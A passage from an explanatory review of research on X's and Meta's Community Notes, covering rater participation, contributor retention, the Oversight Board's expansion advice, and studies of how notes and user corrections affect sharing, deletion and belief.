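Contributors proposed just as many notes for the difficult claims, but far fewer people rated them. The best note on a post received nearly 25 fewer ratings for the hardest claims than for the easiest. Most of the drop was in favourable ratings, and the number of "not helpful" ratings did not fall significantly. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters were avoiding the effort of evaluating difficult claims rather than opposing the notes.

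Laziness is only one possible explanation. Notes on the harder claims linked to fewer sources, so some raters may have read them and remained unsure. Participants often disagreed about how hard a post was to check, which makes the measure of difficulty imprecise. But random disagreement would normally hide a relationship rather than create one. Wack and colleagues also considered whether the harder claims were more often true, in which case raters would have been right to hold back. They fact-checked the claims with a language model and found no significant sign of this.

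Notes about the 2024 US elections had plenty of ratings but little agreement. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes and judged 11 of them accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards. Only two of the notes appeared. The false claim that the 2020 election was stolen was among those left without a note. The sample is tiny and depends on the judgement of ISD's own analysts, but it illustrates a problem that more raters might not solve. If two camps consistently disagree about a note, adding raters from each will give the algorithm stronger evidence that the note is partisan.

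### The supply of contributors

Volunteers do most of this work, and X is finding it harder to keep those who write notes. About 1.4 million users had written or rated a note by June 2026, up from 930,000 at the end of 2024. But the number who write notes each month levelled off at around 40,000 in 2024, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. About 600,000 people a month either write or rate notes.

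Of the people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40 per cent were still writing a year later, compared with 31 per cent of those who started in the second half of 2024. X used to replace writers who left by opening the programme to new countries, but users everywhere can now join. A handful of AI note writers already produce most of the helpful notes, and humans write far fewer of them than they did at their peak.

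Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues suspected that note writers give up because so few of their notes appear. To test this, they compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the publication threshold of 0.40 with those whose first note fell just below it. These notes are likely to be similar in quality, so the main difference is whether the public saw them. Publication raised the estimated chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5. The study therefore could not establish that publication encourages newcomers, or rule out a substantial effect.

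In May 2025, a fault briefly prevented any notes from appearing on X. The number of active contributors fell to 57 per cent of its usual level. Many carried on, which suggests that visibility is not their only motive, although they may not have noticed the fault.

The most active 1 per cent of note authors have written 36 per cent of the helpful notes since 2024. Ratings are also concentrated. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings on X and found that a fifth of raters had submitted roughly four-fifths of them. When they reran X's algorithm without the most active raters, the set of displayed notes changed noticeably, so some notes depend on a few people continuing to take part.

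Nudo and colleagues also found that the most active raters were the most politically polarised. They inferred each rater's leaning from ratings of notes on posts by Democratic and Republican accounts, counting approval of a critical note as opposition to the account's party. A rater who approved only accurate notes could therefore look partisan if most of the notes they rated were on one party's posts. The measure shows which party's posts raters help to correct, but not whether they judge the notes unfairly.

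Concentrated participation also raises the risk that coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appear. X has several safeguards against this, and de la Fuente and colleagues found no strong evidence that foreign influence operations had succeeded. They did find influential users urging followers to vote against notes on the users' own posts.

X has tried to direct contributors' limited time by letting any user with a verified phone number request a note on a post. Once enough people have asked, X's top note writers see an alert on the post. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* found that these alerts led top writers to propose notes sooner. It also found that users requested notes on more widely viewed posts than contributors chose to write about, with averages of 4.8 million and 2.2 million views respectively.

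Requests have so far produced few additional notes. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each. Somebody proposed a note for more than half of them, but the requests seem to have prompted notes on at most 12 per cent. Political posts were less likely than others to get a proposed note. Notes prompted by requests scored as more helpful and less polarised than others, partly because the top writers chose the more misleading posts.

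### What notes do well

Meta defends its programme partly by saying that notes label twice as many posts a day as US fact-checkers did. The company publishes about 240 notes a day, according to *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026). If Meta's comparison uses these notes, fact-checkers would have labelled about 120 posts a day. That is plausible for posts they rated themselves, but the figure probably leaves out the copies that Meta's software then labelled automatically.

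Not all notes correct a falsehood. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Meta's apps in the month before the 2026 midterms, and used a language model to identify the roughly one quarter that were about US politics. Many of these gave opinions or unnecessary context, but some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to label under its old programme.

Notes on X also cover subjects that professional fact-checkers tend to leave alone. About half of the roughly 27,000 notes that de la Fuente and colleagues examined concerned softer subjects such as entertainment and lifestyle, and some warned readers about scams or undisclosed advertisements. These notes can be useful, but they do little to fill the gaps in the election and hurricane samples.

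In research cited by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, medical professionals judged 97 per cent of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Wu and colleagues used language models to test whether health notes were relevant, faithful to their sources and helpful. Only about 73 per cent of the notes that X's raters had approved passed all three tests. A true note could fail for citing a weak source or leaving out context, so the other 27 per cent were not necessarily false. But the result suggests that raters sometimes approve a note because it reads well, without examining its evidence closely.

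People may also trust notes more than a company's or fact-checker's verdict because opposing camps have agreed on them. De la Fuente and colleagues report that people across the political spectrum trust notes, including some whose own posts have received one. They suggest that this trust might decline if notes appeared more often on divisive subjects, but they did not test this.

The worked example shows why X cannot simply lower the threshold. At 0.25, more notes would appear, some of them sooner, but the public would also see the first note in the table, which everybody in one camp had rejected. Published notes would have less of the agreement between camps that may make people trust them.

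### The Oversight Board's opinion

These limits matter more because Meta has decided to expand Community Notes to other countries, which may lack the conditions the system needs. The Oversight Board's March 2026 advisory opinion, *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, accepted that notes could improve online debate if they were fast and numerous enough and protected against manipulation. But it expressed "serious doubts" that they could do much about harmful misinformation, citing the delays, the small number of published notes and their dependence on reliable outside sources.

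The Board recommended that Meta initially leave out countries with any of the following:

- a repressive government and weak civil society, until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities;
- a history of large, coordinated disinformation networks;
- a crisis or protracted conflict;
- persistent obstacles to internet access, including government shutdowns.

It also advised Meta to delay notes in countries whose languages its system cannot handle properly, and to avoid launching them around major elections if it cannot control serious risks to political institutions.

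Another of the Board's concerns follows from the formula. X's algorithm gives each person a single number for viewpoint, and the Board had no information suggesting that Meta's works differently. Suppose a country is divided by both party and ethnicity, and the algorithm has mainly picked up the division between parties. If 90 per cent of raters belong to the ethnic majority, a note that disparages the minority might please all of them, whichever party they support, and offend everyone in the minority. If the minority's members are spread evenly between the parties, the viewpoint number will explain none of this disagreement. With the numbers from the earlier example, the note would score 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and appear. The Board advised extreme caution in such countries, and testing first in places more like those for which Meta already has data.

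The Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion in its opinion, and did not recommend whether Meta should keep its fact-checkers. It objected to replacing them later, after Meta announced its Latin American tests in September. The Board also did not evaluate how well notes had worked in the United States. Meta had given it some figures in confidence, including the average time raters took to agree, but not the detailed data it would have needed.

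Meta told the Board that it planned to release data comparable to X's, including each note's ratings and status history. By early November 2026 it was still publishing only a page of about 40 recent notes, and it declined to tell Mantzarlis when it would release more. Mantzarlis collected thousands of notes from the data feed behind that page, but the feed includes only notes that raters had approved. Outside researchers therefore cannot calculate what share of Meta's proposed notes appear, or check whether its contributors also neglect the claims hardest to verify.

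## What happens to a post and its author after a note appears

After a note appears beneath a false post, readers may stop sharing the post, and its author may delete it or become more careful. Researchers can observe these changes on X, but not what would have happened to the same post without the note. They have to estimate that from other posts, and the obvious comparisons give badly wrong estimates.

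### Why simple comparisons mislead

Posts that get a note are usually more popular to begin with. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, examined tweets from mid-2022, when only participants in the pilot could see notes. Among tweets that contributors considered misleading, those with a note rated helpful got about 3.2 times as many retweets as those without one, even after adjustment for the author's follower count and other characteristics. The notes can hardly have caused this gap, because almost nobody saw them. More likely, popular tweets attracted more raters. The same comparison made after notes became public could therefore wrongly suggest that notes increase sharing.

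Comparing a post before and after the note has the opposite problem. As with the midterm fact-checks, a decline that had already begun would look like an effect of the note.

### Two ways to estimate what a note prevented

Both main studies of notes and sharing rely on posts for which someone proposed a note that never became public. Contributors thought these posts were misleading too, but ordinary readers saw no correction.

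Slaughter and colleagues used synthetic control, a method that blended several unnoted posts into a comparison post with the same history as each noted post up to the moment the note appeared. Suppose a noted post has 1,000 reposts at that moment. At the same age, one unnoted post has 1,400 and another has 600, so an equal blend of the two also has 1,000. Over the next two days, the unnoted posts gain 300 and 100, an average of 200, while the noted post gains only 110. The estimated cut is therefore 45 per cent of reposts after the note (90 out of 200) and 7.5 per cent of lifetime reposts (90 out of 1,200).

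The real blends weight some posts more than others and must match the noted post's whole record of views, likes, replies and reposts. To check the method, Slaughter and colleagues pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier than it did. They found no effect during that hour, as expected if the method is sound.

The other design, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose noted posts go from 100 reposts per hour before the note to 20 after it, while similar posts without a note go from 50 to 25 over the same ages. Reposts of the unnoted posts halved, so one would expect the noted posts to fall to 50 without the notes. They fell to 20, so the notes cut reposts by 60 per cent. The two groups need not start at the same level, but the calculation assumes that without the notes both would have declined in the same proportion.

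Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. They paired each noted post with an unnoted one that had a similar author, topic and tone, and treated the unnoted post as if it had received a note at the same age. Their results held even when they assumed that, for reasons other than the note, the two groups could diverge after it by twice as much as they ever had before it.

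With either design, researchers could still mistake the effect of another event for the effect of the note. If a television report debunks the Ohio story on Wednesday evening, it may persuade raters to approve the note and readers to stop sharing the post at about the same time.

### How much sharing notes prevent

Slaughter and colleagues followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, recording their engagement every five minutes. A note appeared on 6,757 of them. The table shows averages for the noted posts 48 hours after the note appeared, by which time most posts on X have received nearly all their engagement.

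| Measure | Estimate without the note | Actual figure | Effect after the note | Lifetime effect | Share still to come when the note appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 2,234 | 1,975 | −46.1% | −11.6% | 25% |
| Likes | 16,089 | 13,955 | −44.1% | −13.3% | 30% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 2,112 | −21.9% | −6.9% | 32% |
| Views | 2.89 million | 2.73 million | −13.5% | −5.5% | 41% |

Under the accounting rule, the last column is the lifetime effect divided by the effect after the note. For reposts, 11.6 divided by 46.1 is 0.25, so about three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the typical note appeared. Even a note that stopped every later repost would have cut the total by only about a quarter.

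Views fell much less than reposts. When a reader decides not to repost, the post loses only the views that repost would have brought. It still gets views from the author's followers and X's recommendations. Chuai and colleagues report that X's published recommendation algorithm does not demote a post for having a note, so they attribute the fall in reposts to readers' own decisions.

The view figures also imply that about a million of the average noted post's 2.73 million views came after the note appeared. Notes may therefore inform far more people than the small cut in views suggests, if those people read them. The other 1.7 million views came before the note, but X's new chat messages could reach some of those viewers. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts that receive a Community Note* suggests that messages may be harder to ignore than the existing notifications, but the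 data in these studies are too old to show whether they work.

### Shorter chains of reposts

Notes also made repost cascades narrower and shallower. The average breadth (the largest number of reposts at any one step from the author) was 1,388 instead of an estimated 1,571, and the average depth (the longest chain of reposts) was 15.9 steps instead of an estimated 16.6.

Noted posts had smaller cascades, so Slaughter and colleagues compared them with synthetic twins that gained a similar number of reposts after the note. Juul and Ugander had also adjusted for cascade size when comparing true and false stories. With this adjustment, the difference in breadth disappeared, but the noted posts still had shorter chains of reposts.

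A likely reason is that notes have less influence on people who get a post directly from its author, many of whom follow the author and may already trust them. Someone three reposts away may never have heard of the author, and so has less reason to believe the author over the note. If these more distant readers are the ones who stop sharing, long chains of reposts end early while direct reposts continue.

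Chuai and colleagues found evidence for this in a sample of 3,163 posts. Notes cut reposts by 68.2 per cent among users who had never interacted with the author, and by 58.6 per cent among those who had. The gap is modest, so notes also deter many people who have interacted with the author. Slaughter and colleagues' finding about shape is less certain than their finding about size, because they had to infer who reposted from whom, as with the earlier Twitter cascades.

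### Larger effects, but still too late

Chuai and colleagues used a larger and more recent sample of 237,180 posts, published between October 2022 and June 2024 and reposted more than 431 million times. Notes appeared on 36,082 of the posts and cut reposts by an average of 61.2 per cent over the next 12 hours.

The effect grew from 36.3 per cent in the first hour to 53.0 per cent in the second and 67.4 per cent in the twelfth. Knock-on effects could produce this pattern. Notes also became more effective in the months after their launch, which may partly explain why this estimate is higher than the 46.1 per cent from spring 2023.

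Over the first 36 hours after posting, the percentage cut in reposts for each post averaged only 14.9 per cent, and for half of the posts it was 10.1 per cent or less. The average number of reposts fell by more, 19 per cent, from a predicted 2,222 to 1,792, so notes must have prevented a larger share of reposts on the more popular posts.

The gap between 61.2 and 14.9 per cent comes from the delay before notes appear. The median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but noted posts gained half of their 36-hour repost total within 6.25 hours on average. In a simulation in which every note appeared two hours after its post, the total cut rose to 52.3 per cent. When notes appeared after more than 24 hours, the total cut was too small to detect. It is unclear from the simulation how raters who usually disagree could agree within two hours, and the quickest note in the main data took an hour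 and a quarter to appear.

Labels from Meta's old system may have had a similar problem. According to company figures that Chuai and colleagues cite, labelling fact-checked posts and showing them to fewer people cut later sharing by about 80 per cent, but labels on false election posts cut total sharing by only about 8 per cent. The two figures are different measures taken on different posts, so they do not isolate the effect of delay.

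Notes worked about equally well on left-leaning and right-leaning users, with cuts of 62.5 and 62.6 per cent. They also equally deterred people who often saw misinformation and people who rarely did. The effect was weaker, though still substantial, on political and health posts and on posts from accounts with many followers, which are often the posts where a falsehood can do the most harm.

The quality and wording of notes may also matter. Chuai and colleagues found larger effects for notes with higher helpfulness scores, and Slaughter and colleagues did so for moderately long notes in simple language. Neither team could show that these features caused the difference, because contributors may write simpler notes when a claim is easier to disprove.

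### X's own test and the roll-out study

During the pilot, X, then called Twitter, randomly showed notes to some users and not to others as they used the app normally. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) reported in *Birdwatch* that users who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the posts. The researchers all worked for Twitter, but their test has an advantage over the later studies because randomisation let them compare two groups of users on the same posts. The true effect may have been larger, because delays in the data system sometimes led Twitter to misidentify who had seen a note.

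The test measured the chance that a person who sees a post will share it, not the total number of shares. The total can fall further, because each repost prevented also prevents the reposts it would have led to. Suppose a post would have gained another 100 reposts directly from its author's audience, and each repost leads on average to 0.6 more. The total would be 100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250. If a note makes everybody 30 per cent less likely to repost, there are 70 direct reposts, each leading to 0.42 more, and the total is 70 / (1 − 0.42), or about 121. This is a fall of 52 per cent, which is between the estimates of Slaughter and colleagues and of Chuai and colleagues.

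The roll-out study by Chuai and colleagues seems to contradict this, since it found no evidence that introducing notes reduced total retweets or likes of misleading tweets. It compared tweets from before and after 6 October 2022, when Twitter began showing notes to everyone in the United States. Retweets of tweets with a helpful note fell by 35.5 per cent relative to misleading tweets whose notes stayed hidden. But in the same comparison, retweets of tweets that contributors considered not misleading, which had no visible notes, fell by 39.5 per cent. Notes are therefore unlikely to explain the 35.5 per cent fall.

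Chuai and colleagues found no significant effect on retweets when they compared the noted tweets directly with those considered not misleading. They estimated a 17 per cent cut, with an uncertainty range from a 41 per cent cut to a 17 per cent rise, which is consistent with a lifetime effect of 12 or 15 per cent.

Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with the later studies. After the roll-out, tweets with notes scoring just above the publication threshold of 0.40 got no fewer retweets than tweets with notes just below it, and the uncertainty range runs only from an 8 per cent cut to a 48 per cent rise. Delay is the most plausible explanation. Notes in those early months took more than two days on average to appear, so most had little sharing left to prevent. Chuai and colleagues found no clear effect for the fastest quarter of notes either, but even these could take nearly 14 hours.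 They also had only each tweet's final totals, which would hardly change even if a note sharply cut the last few retweets.

The later study by Chuai and colleagues, which shares several authors with the roll-out study, also found a smaller lifetime effect in the programme's first months, so the results are compatible. A note can make each reader about 30 per cent less likely to share a post and halve its later reposts, yet barely change its total reposts if the note appears two days late.

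The effect across all false posts is even smaller, because most never get a note. In Indicator's audit, about a fifth of the false posts on X had one. If each note cuts a post's lifetime reposts by 12 to 15 per cent, notes prevent 2 or 3 per cent of all reposts of false posts, or somewhat more if notes tend to appear on popular posts. A comparison of the whole platform before and after the roll-out could easily miss a change of that size.

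### Posts that authors delete

Some authors respond to a note by deleting the post. Chuai and colleagues could not count deletions after each note because X's data do not show when an author deleted a post, so they compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below 0.40, as Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues did with newcomers' first notes.

At the threshold where a note became visible, it raised the odds that an author would delete the post by 94.3 per cent. The share of authors who deleted their posts rose by a smaller percentage than the odds, and the size of that rise depends on how many would have done so anyway. If 5 per cent would have deleted a post without a note, for example, the share rises to about 9 per cent. There was no similar jump in posts that disappeared because X had suspended the account or the author had made it private, so the company does not seem to have punished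 authors for receiving notes.

Researchers from three US universities estimated a smaller effect, finding that posts with public notes were 32 per cent more likely to be deleted (University of Rochester, *The most effective online fact-checkers?*, 2025). A percentage change in odds is always larger than the matching change in probability, but when few posts are deleted, this explains little of the gap between the two estimates. In both studies, notes made deletion more likely, which stops the post from spreading further but also removes the note.

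### What authors post next

An author can delete one post without becoming more careful, so Chuai, Renault and colleagues tracked 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. Their study covers 29,049 noted posts, 28,886 similar posts whose notes stayed hidden, and 11.9 million other original posts by the same accounts.

After their first visible note, authors posted about as much as before, relative to the comparison group. Posting fell by an estimated 0.1 per cent, and a change of more than about 3 per cent in either direction is unlikely. Chuai and colleagues also found no change after second, third or later notes.

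They then used a GPT model to judge whether the accounts' other posts were misleading. The number of misleading posts rose by an estimated 3.8 per cent, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 0.7 per cent to a rise of 8.4 per cent. The rise could be due to chance, but a large fall is unlikely. The comparison covered only the four days on either side of the note, so it could have missed authors who changed more slowly.

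The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand wrote 10.2 per cent more posts after their first note. Over four weeks, their misleading posts increased by an estimated 8.3 per cent, but this result was no longer statistically significant once Chuai and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. The share of posts that were misleading did not clearly change, which suggests that these accounts posted more of both misleading and other material.

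The increase was clearest, at 11.9 per cent, for misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic. These authors may have moved towards subjects that attract fewer notes, or posted more of what they usually did. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the authors had read the notes.

Authors who ignore notes seem to lose few followers. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around the time of 3,516 posts, using posts whose notes were hidden or had not yet appeared for comparison. It found no meaningful decline after a note appeared. People often follow an account because they like its author or share its politics, and one correction may not change either.

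In an exploratory analysis, Chuai and colleagues found that users' later posts each got fewer reposts and replies during the first week after a note. That could weaken the incentive to post falsehoods, but there was no detectable fall in the number of posts these users made.

Chuai and colleagues' study of authors includes only accounts that were still accessible when they collected the data. It leaves out accounts that X had suspended or that users had closed, which may include the worst ones. If notes drove some habitual spreaders of falsehoods to leave, the study would miss that benefit, but it would also miss any who opened a new account and carried on.

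### Copies that these studies do not follow

All of the estimates of sharing are for individual posts, not for the claims in them. Suppose the note on the Ohio post prevents 40 reposts, but 25 of the people who would have reposted it share one of the 40 rewritten versions instead. A study of the original post would correctly find 40 fewer reposts, although people shared the claim only 15 fewer times. Such a study could also underestimate how much sharing the note prevents, because readers who learn from the note that the warehouse held furniture may ignore the rewritten versions too.

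Copies can also distort the comparison, because both designs assume that a note affects only the post it appears on. If one of the rewritten versions is in the comparison group and gains the 25 reposts that the original lost, the gap between them widens and the study overestimates the note's effect. If readers of the note ignore the rewritten version, the comparison post also loses reposts and the study underestimates the effect. To find out how often either happens, researchers would have to group posts by claim before comparing them.

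Posts that get notes may also be unusually easy to correct. Wack, Warren and Alam found that raters neglect the vaccine claims that are hardest to check, so the estimates come disproportionately from simple falsehoods. A note about a more complicated claim might persuade fewer readers, even if it appeared on time.

These data are also limited to X, so a post its author deleted would count as a success even if a screenshot of it kept circulating on Facebook without a note.

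## Experiments on whether people accept corrections and pass them on

Reposts fall after a note appears, but some readers who don't repost may still believe the post and want to avoid an argument. To separate belief from behaviour, researchers randomly assign some participants to see a correction, then ask all participants what they believe and whether they would share the post.

### Short replies from other users

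Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested replies from ordinary users. In March 2021 they showed nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six false, to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. One group saw the posts alone. Another saw a short reply saying the claim was wrong beneath four of the false posts. A third saw replies with a preview of a news organisation's fact-check. Participants rated how accurate each claim was and how likely they were to share the post, both on scales from 0 to 3. The table shows how much the average ratings of false posts differed from the first group's.

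| Country | Accuracy, reply only | Accuracy, reply with link | Sharing, reply only | Sharing, reply with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Brazil | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| India | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |

A fall of 0.1 is equivalent to one participant in ten moving down a single step, for example from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate". In percentage terms, the falls range from 1.2% to 11.6%. Only the two Indian figures for replies with a link are statistically significant. British participants mostly disbelieved the claims to begin with, so the replies had little belief to reduce.

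Including a link to the fact-check made no clear difference when Altay and colleagues combined the results from the three countries. Participants could not open the fact-check, but they could read its title and see which organisation had published it.

*The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) found more consistent effects among about 6,600 people in the United Kingdom, Italy and Germany. In 25 of 29 comparisons, corrective comments lowered the perceived accuracy of false posts and participants' intention to like or share them. Giving the comments up to 190 likes, adding more corrective comments or including a link to a fact-checking site did not noticeably increase the effect.

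People may treat a critical comment as a quick warning and pay little attention to the evidence behind it. In support of this, Stöckel and colleagues found that comments worked about as well on participants who scored low on a test of reflective thinking as on those who scored high.

Politeness also seems to matter little to onlookers. Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, showed 610 Americans a simulated Twitter feed with a false post claiming that pasteurisation destroys the nutrients in milk. Corrective replies reduced belief in the claim by similar amounts whether they were neutral, sympathetic or insulting. One reply added that pasteurisation protects people from bacteria, and participants who saw it were also less likely to think raw milk was safe, although the false post had not mentioned safety. A correction might therefore weaken belief in a related claim before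 people see it, which would be useful when a story changes as people retell it.

### A feed in which people could ignore the correction

In most of these experiments, participants had to look at each post. *Political Misinformation and Factual Corrections on the Facebook News Feed* (Porter and Wood, 2022) instead used a simulated feed that mixed false stories, corrections and non-political items, and let people choose which to read. The false stories had circulated on Facebook and included claims about Greta Thunberg and about immigrants with measles. Each correction contradicted a false story and linked to a longer fact-check. In one experiment, Porter and Wood showed the correction above a copy of the false story, and in the other they blurred the copy.

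The corrections improved the accuracy of beliefs by 0.62 points on a five-point scale. This is about 15 per cent of the scale's range, compared with at most 5 or 6 per cent in the study by Altay and colleagues. The corrections may have had a larger effect because they appeared as separate items in the feed, which are more prominent than short comments. The two studies also used different false stories, some of which were probably easier to correct than others.

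According to *Corrections on Facebook news feed found to reduce misinformation* (2022), a summary from Porter's university, liberals and conservatives responded similarly, but the simulation left out friends and other social ties. Participants could ignore the corrections, but the survey gave them only a few other items to look at, so they had less to distract them than Facebook users, who can keep scrolling indefinitely.

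### The early claim that corrections backfire

In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that a correction could strengthen the belief it was meant to weaken. Strong conservatives who read a correction of George W. Bush's false statements about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more likely to believe those statements. Later studies, including one by Nyhan, did not find similar effects, as Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Implied Truth Effect*.

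In their own results, however, a "FALSE" stamp had a larger effect on the false headlines that people had a political reason to believe. Participants would consider sharing 33.7 per cent of false headlines that favoured their own party, but only 16.7 per cent when the headlines carried the stamp. For headlines that favoured the other party, the stamp cut the figure from 26.0 to 14.7 per cent. Porter, Wood and Kirby (2017), in *Sex Trafficking, Russian Infiltration, Birth Certificates, and Pedophilia*, likewise found that people accepted corrections of false news stories regardless of their ideology.

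People can accept a correction without changing their political attitudes. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (2022), Coppock, Gross and colleagues report eight experiments from the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. Fact-checks reliably made beliefs more accurate but had minuscule effects on attitudes. Someone could accept that the Ohio ballots were safe in the courthouse and still distrust the county's election officials as much as before.

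### What corrected users share next

Onlookers have less at stake than the person whose post is wrong. In a field experiment on Twitter, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues identified 2,000 users who had shared one of 11 false political articles. Automated accounts that looked like ordinary users replied politely that the article might not be true and linked to a Snopes fact-check.

Over the next 24 hours, the quality of the news sources these users retweeted fell by roughly 1 per cent, the partisan slant of their retweets rose by just over 1 per cent, and toxic language in the retweets rose by about 3 per cent, according to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* The tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse.

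Rand, one of the researchers, suggests that a public correction makes people think about embarrassment and other social matters instead of accuracy. This would affect retweets most, because people put less thought into them than into their own tweets. Partisan hostility is a less likely explanation, since the effect was slightly larger when the correcting account seemed to share the user's politics.

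This differs from the backfire that Nyhan and Reifler described, because the experiment showed that users' other retweets became slightly worse, not that users believed the corrected article more strongly. It is also consistent with the finding that users on X barely changed what they posted after receiving a community note, since that study counted original posts. The effects are small and cover a single day, and the reported results do not show whether the replies persuaded anyone else who read them. The results are therefore a weak reason to stop correcting people in public, but they suggest that a reply may help its other readers more than the person it addresses.

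### Mistaken corrections

Ordinary users can also call a true post false. In *What to Believe*, Anspach and Carlson (2020) randomly assigned people to read a news article about Donald Trump's approval ratings, a Facebook-style preview of it, or the preview with a comment that contained false information. Stöckel and colleagues report that participants were more likely to cite the commenter's information as accurate than the information in the preview.

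Stöckel and colleagues found the same problem with other subjects. In all but one of their tests, people judged true posts less accurate when comments wrongly disputed them. In Germany this happened even when the post displayed the logo of an established news organisation. The top comment on one post from the news programme *tagesschau*, about record melting caused by Saharan dust, was a single word meaning "fearmongering".

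These comments were effective without evidence, and adding a link that seemed to support them did not make them more effective. If a comment can lower belief in almost anything, the benefit of replies depends on how often the people who write them are right. Suppose a feed contains 900 true posts and 100 false ones. If users dispute 5 per cent of the true posts and 40 per cent of the false ones, 45 true posts and 40 false ones will have a critical comment. Bridging is meant to filter out such mistakes before a note appears, but replies are posted without that filter.

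### Explanations and timing

Most community notes explain what is wrong with a post, whereas some platform labels only mark it as false. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) compared the two in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* by showing 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. The misleading posts appeared with no correction, a flag without an explanation attributed to either experts or the community, or a real note from X.

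| Correction | Trust in it, from 0 to 1 | Increase in how misleading the post seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag from experts | 0.59 | 7.1 percentage points |
| Flag from the community | 0.57 | 6.0 percentage points |
| Community note | 0.63 | 9.6 percentage points |

Participants trusted the community's flag slightly less than the experts' flag, so the higher trust in notes seems to come from the explanation rather than from who wrote it. Biden supporters and Trump supporters both trusted notes more than flags without an explanation, although the gain was smaller for Trump supporters when a note corrected a post that suited their politics. X's raters had already approved all the notes in the experiment, so they were probably better than the average proposed note.

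The finding is consistent with the weak effect of links in the experiments on replies, because readers can see the explanation in a note itself but mostly have to open a link to find one.

The timing of a correction may also affect how well people remember it. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed participants 36 true and false headlines with "true" or "false" tags. The tags appeared just before each headline, alongside it or just after participants had read and rated it. A week later, participants rated the headlines again without tags. Tags shown after the headline reduced mistaken ratings by 25.3 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown before the headline increased mistakes by 6.6 per cent in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7 per cent in another.

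This does not mean that platforms should delay their notes, because the advantage of later tags came mainly from true headlines, which platforms rarely label. For false headlines alone, tags shown after the headline and tags shown alongside it did not differ significantly. The later tags also appeared only seconds after the headline, in a survey where nobody could share it in the meantime. The result is more encouraging for efforts to reach people who have already seen a false post, such as X's chat messages, but those arrive hours or days later.

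### Posts left without a label

A label on one false post can affect how people judge the posts around it. If some false headlines carry warnings, readers may assume that the rest have passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect.

In the main test of sharing, 1,568 social media users who were willing to share political content saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw no labels. Another saw a "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the false headlines. A third group saw "FALSE" stamps on 12 false headlines and "TRUE" stamps on 12 true ones.

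Without labels, participants would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. When some had "FALSE" stamps, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent for stamped headlines but rose to 36.2 per cent for unstamped false ones. The average still fell, to about 21 per cent, because three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped. If only a fifth had been stamped and the two effects had stayed the same size, the average would have been about 32 per cent, higher than without labels.

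The effects would probably not stay the same size, however. Pennycook and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show why a reasonable person might trust an unlabelled headline more. Suppose that half of all headlines are false and that fact-checkers make no mistakes. The chance that an unlabelled headline is true is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × share of false headlines left unlabelled)

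If half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers label three-quarters of the false ones, an unlabelled headline has an 80 per cent chance of being true, compared with only 56 per cent if they label a fifth. Readers who knew how few falsehoods get a note on X would therefore have little reason to trust a post just because it has no note.

Many readers probably do not know that unlabelled headlines may not have been fact-checked. In an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, with 5,271 participants and less conspicuous warnings, the warnings' effect on unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as their effect on labelled ones. Of the participants asked about unlabelled headlines, 21.5 per cent thought fact-checkers had verified them.

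Other experiments have had mixed results. Altay and colleagues found that corrections had no significant effect on the two false posts they left uncorrected, perhaps because people don't expect ordinary users to check everything. Drolsbach and colleagues found that unlabelled true posts seemed less misleading when other posts had corrections, by about 5 percentage points for flags and 3 for notes, which made participants' judgements more accurate. The experiment could not show whether unlabelled false posts would also seem less misleading, because every misleading post had a flag or note.

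In the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, adding "TRUE" stamps removed the problem, because participants could then tell that an unstamped headline was unchecked. Doing this on a real platform would require checkers to spend time on true posts as well.

### Whether people pass corrections on

The experiments described here provide little evidence on whether people share corrections as readily as falsehoods. Altay, Stöckel, Pennycook and their colleagues asked participants whether they would share a post or headline, but not whether they would share its correction. The predictions of the hoax model by Tambuscio and colleagues depend on its assumption that debunkings and hoaxes spread in the same way, which these experiments do little to test.

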